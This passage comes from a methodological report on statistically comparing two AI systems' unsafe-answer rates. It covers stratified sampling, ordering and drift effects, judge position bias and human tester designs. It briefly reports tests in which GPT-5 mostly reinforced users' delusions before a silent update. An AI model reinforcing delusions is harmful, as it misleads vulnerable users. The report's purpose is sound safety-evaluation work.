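Rare failures also make the standard error hard to estimate. The Neyman sample of 510 easy prompts has about a 36% chance of containing no discordant prompts. The estimated variance for that group would then be zero, and the evaluator would report a standard error of about 0.17 points instead of 0.25. Sampling more easy prompts than the formula recommends reduces this risk.

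Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same kind of misallocation in data from 19 question-answering systems. Each system answered 1,000 questions, and an automatic score estimated whether the evidence supported each answer. They divided the answers into ten groups by score and compared proportional sampling with an approximate Neyman rule, using 250 human labels per system. The rule's effect on the mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In one of the worst cases, the automatic scores in the top group were almost all close to 1, so the rule cut that group's sample from 25 labels to 5, but people accepted only 77% of the group's answers.

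A pilot test can reveal such problems, but it introduces others. Liu, Zou and colleagues used about a fifth of the labels for a pilot, set the remaining sample sizes from its results, then averaged all the labels within each group. This caused the same kind of bias as using a pilot to decide how often to repeat each prompt. The bias reached 1.83 percentage points, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 75–91% of the time. Weighting the pilot labels differently removed the bias but increased the variance. The researchers recommend starting with proportional sampling and fixing the sample sizes before collecting any labels.

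Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, likewise reject Neyman allocation because estimating each group's variance would take too many labels. They sample proportionally across groups, but within each group they favor items the classifier is less certain about and weight the results to correct for this. On a set of handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.99%, their method with 100 labels had about a ninth of the mean squared error of simple random sampling. Grouping also reduced the harm from a misleading score. On a small medical dataset, favoring uncertain items did slightly worse than random sampling when the items weren't grouped and considerably better when they were.

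### Adjusting the result afterwards

An evaluator who has already drawn a random sample can still use the difficulty score to correct an imbalance in the sample. Suppose hard prompts make up 10% of the population in the worked example but 12% of the sample. The unadjusted difference would be about 1.2 points, and weighting the groups by their population shares brings it back to 1 point.

For a score that takes many values, regression does the same job:

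adjusted difference = observed difference − β × (average score in the sample − average score in the population),

where β measures how much d changes as the score rises. In a large sample, the best straight-line adjustment reduces the variance by the square of the correlation between d and the score. Like proportional sampling, it removes only the variance in the difference that the score predicts. In the worked example, weighting by population shares would save about the same 5%.

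The gain in precision can be small. In the running example, where A's expected failure probability is always twice B's, a score that captures half of the covariance between the two systems' failures explains about 12% of the variance of d. Adjusting for that score lowers the standard error from 0.54 to 0.51 percentage points.

Bai and colleagues explain that a naive regression adjustment in a randomized trial is not guaranteed to improve precision, but that more careful methods are guaranteed to do so in large samples. Stratification and adjustment also remove much of the same variance, so the evaluator should not expect the full benefit of both. After Liu, Zou and colleagues sampled from ten score groups, even the best possible linear correction within those groups reduced the mean squared error by only 1–5%.

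### Measured gains, and why they may not carry over

The reported benefits of stratified sampling vary widely. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by the predicted chance that a classifier would label them correctly, then estimated its accuracy from a small sample. Depending on the dataset, the method either saved no labels or needed only about a fifth or a tenth as many. The gains were generally larger when the predictions better separated correct answers from wrong ones. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than simple random sampling when it relied on the classifier's uncorrected confidence.

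Results for language models are more modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) had a smaller model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed. It then used the smaller model's consistency to decide how many of the larger model's answers to check in each group. With 70 answers checked, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with simple random sampling, equivalent to a 15% smaller standard error.

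Liu, Liu and colleagues add a constant of 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation to guard against overconfidence. The estimate can't exceed 0.5, so the rule never samples one group more than about 1.7 times as densely as another, apart from rounding and minimum sizes. On one test of academic knowledge, proportional sampling lowered the mean squared error by an average of 8.6%, and their rule lowered it by 16.3%. Knowing the true standard deviations would have lowered it by 17.2%. A program could check the answers to all the questions, so the results are weak evidence about refusals.

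Both studies estimate one system's score, not the difference between two. Much of their gain in precision comes from predicting which questions are hard, but comparing two systems on the same prompts already cancels the difficulty that affects both equally. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a 28% reduction would apply in full on top of the reduction from pairing.

Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, compared two versions of a search engine on the same queries, stratified by topic and popularity. At 2,000 queries, they report a standard deviation 52% lower than with simple random sampling. But their formula for the smallest detectable difference uses 2σ²/n, the variance for two independent samples, with no covariance term. They also attribute most of the variation in search quality to differences between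 queries, which pairing removes anyway. The 52% reduction is therefore not evidence that stratifying adds precision beyond pairing.

Optimizing the sample separately for each system can undo part of the benefit of pairing, because systems with different sample sizes answer partly different questions, which reduces the shared variation that pairing can cancel. *ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 5% pilot and Neyman allocation to choose sample sizes separately for each of 304 language models. This cut the cost by 70% compared with running all 207,843 questions, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the full one. The comparison does not show how well a random sample of the same size would have done.

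Liu, Zou and colleagues measured this effect on their 19 systems. The approximate Neyman rule reduced the error in the estimated score for 13 of them, but the evaluator picked the best system in 97.2% of simulated tests, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels per system, the evaluator picked the wrong system 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% with proportional sampling. At 250 labels, about 80% of the increase in the average variance of the pairwise differences came from a loss of positive covariance between the systems' errors. For comparisons between the best system and its two closest rivals, most of the increase came from larger errors in the individual scores.

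To keep the benefit of pairing, an evaluator should draw a single stratified sample for both systems, with more prompts from groups where the difference between the systems varies most. A score that predicts the result of the comparison would be more useful for forming these groups than one that predicts difficulty. Liu, Zou and colleagues had automatic judges estimate which of two answers people would prefer, then grouped the pairs of answers by that estimate. Sampling proportionally from these groups reduced the mean squared error of the estimated average human preference by 7–38%. A safety evaluator could similarly use an automatic judge to find prompts on which the two systems' answers seem to differ in safety, and send more of those to human reviewers. Both systems must answer the prompts first, so this method reduces the number of human labels needed but not the number of answers.

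## Does it matter which system answers first?

When both systems answer every prompt, the evaluator can randomize only which system answers first. *Registration of phase 3 crossover trials on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that a parallel trial randomly assigns each participant to one treatment, while a crossover trial gives each participant both treatments in a random order. Giving both systems the same prompt resembles a crossover trial, with the prompt in place of the patient, while giving them different but matched prompts resembles a parallel trial of matched patients.

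### What random order does in a crossover trial

In the simplest crossover trial, half of the participants receive treatment A and then B, and the other half receive B and then A. The analyst subtracts each person's outcome under B from their outcome under A. In theory, such a trial needs half as many participants as a parallel trial to reach the same precision, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*. It needs even fewer if outcomes vary less within one person than between people, as they usually do.

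This saving comes from comparing each person with themselves. The random order instead guards against period effects. A period effect is a change between the first and second period that would happen under either treatment, such as the natural worsening of a disease.

Crossover trials can also have carryover, where the first treatment still has an effect during the second period. A placebo given after a drug may seem to work because traces of the drug remain in the patient's body. Researchers usually leave a gap between the treatments, called a washout period. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviewed such trials and found that 25% had no washout period.

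Calls to a language model normally have neither problem, because each call starts a new conversation. If the service is also stable, A's answer to a prompt is unsafe with probability p_A whether A goes first or second, and B's answer doesn't affect it. Suppose p_A is 0.3 and p_B is 0.2. In either order, the probability that only A fails is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that only B fails is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The difference between the two outcomes therefore has the same mean and variance, so randomizing the order leaves the standard error unchanged, at 0.54 percentage points in the running example.

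### A short model of drift

Now suppose that something raises the failure rate of whichever system answers second by an amount γ. If τ is the true difference between A's rate and B's, the expected results are

A first: τ − γ

B first: τ + γ.

If A always goes first, the estimate is too low by γ, however many prompts the test contains. With a true difference of 2 percentage points and a drift of 1 point, the evaluator would expect to measure a difference of 1 point. The bias is almost twice the standard error. If each system goes first on half of the prompts, the errors from the two halves cancel.

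Tossing a coin for each prompt removes the bias on average but adds a little variance, because 1,000 tosses seldom split exactly 500 to 500. Each toss either adds the drift γ to that prompt's difference or subtracts it, so the variance of the estimate rises by γ²/n. In the running example, a drift of 1 point raises the variance per prompt from 0.0296 to 0.0297. A drift of 5 points would raise it to about 0.0321, which gives a standard error of 0.57 points.

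The evaluator can avoid this extra variance by randomly choosing exactly 500 prompts for A to answer first. They should then compute the standard error from the spread of the differences within each order, because the ordinary formula would still count the drift as noise.

The schedule of the whole test matters more than the order within each prompt. Suppose both systems' failure rates rise steadily by 2 points during a test. If the evaluator runs all of A's prompts before any of B's, B's failure rate will look 1 point higher relative to A's than it should. If the evaluator instead sends each prompt to A and then immediately to B, the bias in a test of 1,000 prompts is about 0.001 points.

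### Hosted models that change during a test

Providers run most commercial models on their own servers and can change them at any time. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider alters the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name.

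*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a large change in how GPT-5 responded to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The paper compares tests of two OpenAI models in early October 2025 with results that another project obtained in mid-August from the same 14 opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behavior, such as pushing back. In October, it showed about ten times as much helpful behavior as harmful behavior, although the model name in the API had not changed.

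Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a difference in testing procedure is an unlikely explanation. Kaplan points out that OpenAI can direct this model name to updated versions. An evaluator can avoid this kind of change by using a fixed, dated version of a model where the provider offers one.

Even when the model version is fixed, changes to the product around it can affect the results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding tool in March and April 2026, which affected different users on different dates. The last was an instruction to keep answers short, added on April 16 and removed on April 20. It lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7 by 3% on one evaluation, although weeks of earlier testing had shown no problem. Someone who tested Opus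 4.6 in the tool on April 15 and Opus 4.7 on April 17 could have blamed the newer model for the drop. Testing both on April 17 would have avoided this error, because the instruction would have affected both scores. People who used the models directly through the programming interface were unaffected.

The main remedy is therefore to interleave the two systems, with a random or balanced order within each prompt to remove the small remaining drift. This works for changes that affect both systems equally. If A's failure rate rises from 4% to 6% halfway through the test while B's stays at 2%, an interleaved test will give a difference of about 3 points. That is the correct average for the period, but the difference was 2 points before the change and 4 points after it.

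To detect such a change, the evaluator can repeat some prompts at the end of the test and look for an imbalance between new failures and new successes. Some answers will differ even if the model has not changed. Kaplan cites a comparison of 2023 models in which the same version's answers differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when the researchers asked again.

A judge that runs on a company's servers can change too. If it scores A's answers one month and B's the next, interleaving the answers does not correct for that change. The evaluator should save all the answers and have the judge score them together in random order.

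### Server load and time of day

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when it received the same request 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued "Queens, New York" and 8 continued "New York City". With software that made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

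That software took 42 to 55 seconds for a task that normally took 26. *CoRun* (2026) reports that the standard versions of two widely used serving programs can still give answers that depend on the batch.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these rounding differences matter considerably for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly matter for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1. So prompts that a system is about as likely to refuse as to comply with are probably affected most.

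Rounding can produce a kind of carryover within one system. Servers often store their calculations for a piece of text and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) shows that this reuse can change the later answer. But the content of the first answer does not pass to the second, and there is no obvious reason for rounding to favor unsafe answers. The carryover therefore acts as variation in answers, which the standard error already includes.

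Load would cause bias if a provider saved computing power at busy times by serving a weaker version of the model. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such a pattern by giving a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.632 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no long-term trend. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, and the fitted cycles spanned 0.139 from lowest to highest.

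The share sounds large because averaging ten answers had already removed most of the variation between answers. Judging by their reported strength, the cycles account for only about 2% of the variance of a single answer. There was also no peak at exactly 24 hours, which Tschisgale and Wulff attribute to a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends. They suggest server load as a cause but do not measure it.

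Other evidence, however, suggests that the quality of a model's answers depends little on when it is run. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data analysis task over five days. Responses were faster at the weekend, but average performance was fairly stable. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The company attributed a decline in the quality of Claude's answers that summer to three infrastructure bugs.

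An evaluator who interleaves prompts to the two systems doesn't need to know whether order matters, because both systems answer at nearly the same times. Interleaving cannot make two companies' servers equally busy, so a test meant to describe ordinary use should also run at different times of the day and week.

### Judges that favor one position

When a judge sees two answers side by side, the order in which the systems produced them does not matter, but the judge may favor one because of its position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer displayed on 21 of 29 questions (72%), which is significantly more than half. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29 (59%), which is not significantly more than half. With so few questions, these results do not establish that GPT-4.1-mini is less biased.

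*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed 1,120 pairs of answers to three judges in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent for 25.3% of the pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% with a small Qwen model and 76.2% with Llama3-8B. Some inconsistency comes from chance. A judge that picked winners at random would be inconsistent on half the pairs, or two thirds if it could also declare a tie. Llama3-8B exceeded both figures, so it must have systematically favored one position.

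Suppose two systems, A and B, are equally safe and the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. If A's answer always comes first, A will appear to win 60% of the comparisons. Randomizing the display order brings A's expected share to 50%. Showing every pair in both orders cancels the preference on each prompt but requires twice as many judgments.

*DIAL* (2026) instead includes the display order in its statistical model, so that the analyst can estimate the judge's preference for a position and remove its effect. This works only if the order varies, because if A always came first, the analyst could not distinguish a preference for A from a preference for the first position.

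Most measurements of failure rates use a judge that scores one answer at a time, which avoids this problem. But *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that such a judge's score can depend on the order in which its instructions list the possible scores or the criteria. If the order is the same for both systems, part of this error may cancel, like other judge errors. Varying the order and averaging the scores reduces the error further.

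### People who learn during the test

A human tester is the closest equivalent of a patient in a crossover trial, but a washout period can't make someone forget a skill. In a test of how much AI systems help novices, randomizing the order would balance the general benefit of practice, but participants would no longer be novices when they used the second system. Each system therefore needs its own group of people.

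In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to separate groups, one using the internet alone and the other using the internet and AI models. They randomized participants in the morning and afternoon sessions separately. After eight weeks, 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) had completed the main sequence of tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, too wide to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

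Separate groups can still influence each other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, warns that participants may share information or use commercial AI tools after hours. The AI systems may also change during the test. For example, Hong and colleagues gave their AI group access to two new models during the final weeks.

Expert participants can work under both conditions as long as each task is new. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. Before each task, the programmer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed.

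On average, the 136 tasks with AI took 34% longer than the 110 without it. But the tasks with AI also had slightly longer forecasts, so chance had probably made them a little harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the regression

log(time) = α + β × AI + λ × log(forecast without AI) + error,

where AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 otherwise. The estimated slowdown, e^β − 1, was 19%. METR (2026), the research organization behind the study, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

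A baseline difficulty score is useful here because nobody can complete the same task for the first time twice. The programmers wrongly expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but they were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer. For tasks done without AI, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times. If the correlation was similar on the logarithmic scale and in both groups, adjusting for the forecasts reduced the standard error by about a fifth.

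A coin toss decided which tasks allowed AI, but the programmers then chose the order in which to do them. If they did the tasks without AI first, while they had more energy, AI would have looked slower than it was. Randomizing the order as well would have prevented this. Becker and colleagues heard no reports of it but could not rule it out. They also checked for learning, and the slowdown was similar when they excluded up to the first eight AI tasks of each programmer.

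In a follow-up study, 30% to 50% of the programmers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. They did this before the coin toss, so randomization could not correct for it, and the study probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR considers the new estimates unreliable for this reason. Evaluators who test AI systems directly avoid this problem because they choose the prompts themselves.

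### Testers who adapt to the replies

When a tester adapts to each system's replies, the conversations diverge. This divergence is part of what the test measures and does not depend on which system went first. Kirgis and colleagues had the model Kimi K2 play the user for 20 turns, and they used ChatGPT's temporary chats so that earlier conversations on the same account could not affect later ones.

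Order matters if the tester carries lessons from one system to the other. Let c_A be the increase in B's failure rate when the tester has already attacked A, and c_B the increase in A's failure rate when the tester has already attacked B. With a balanced order, the expected difference is

τ + (c_B − c_A)/2.

Balancing the order removes the bias only if attacking A first helps testers against B as much as attacking B first helps them against A. This may not hold, since a tester probably learns more from a system that fails often. Suppose A's true failure rate is 2 points higher than B's, attacking A first raises B's measured rate by 3 points, and attacking B first raises A's by 1 point. If half the testers start with each system, the expected measured difference is only 1 point, and adding testers would not correct the error.

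An automated tester can start each conversation with no memory of the other system, which removes the carryover. A human tester can't do this, so the safer design is to randomly assign separate testers to the two systems, even though it needs more testers. If testers are scarce and each must attack both systems, the evaluator can compare only each tester's first conversation, which no earlier attack has affected, and check whether the full data give a similar result.

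Sending B the messages that a tester wrote for A would make the prompts identical again but introduce a different bias. A would tend to look less safe because the tester shaped those messages around A's weaknesses. The same bias arises when an evaluator selects prompts on which A has already failed. A fairer set would include equal numbers of messages developed against each system, or messages developed against a third system.
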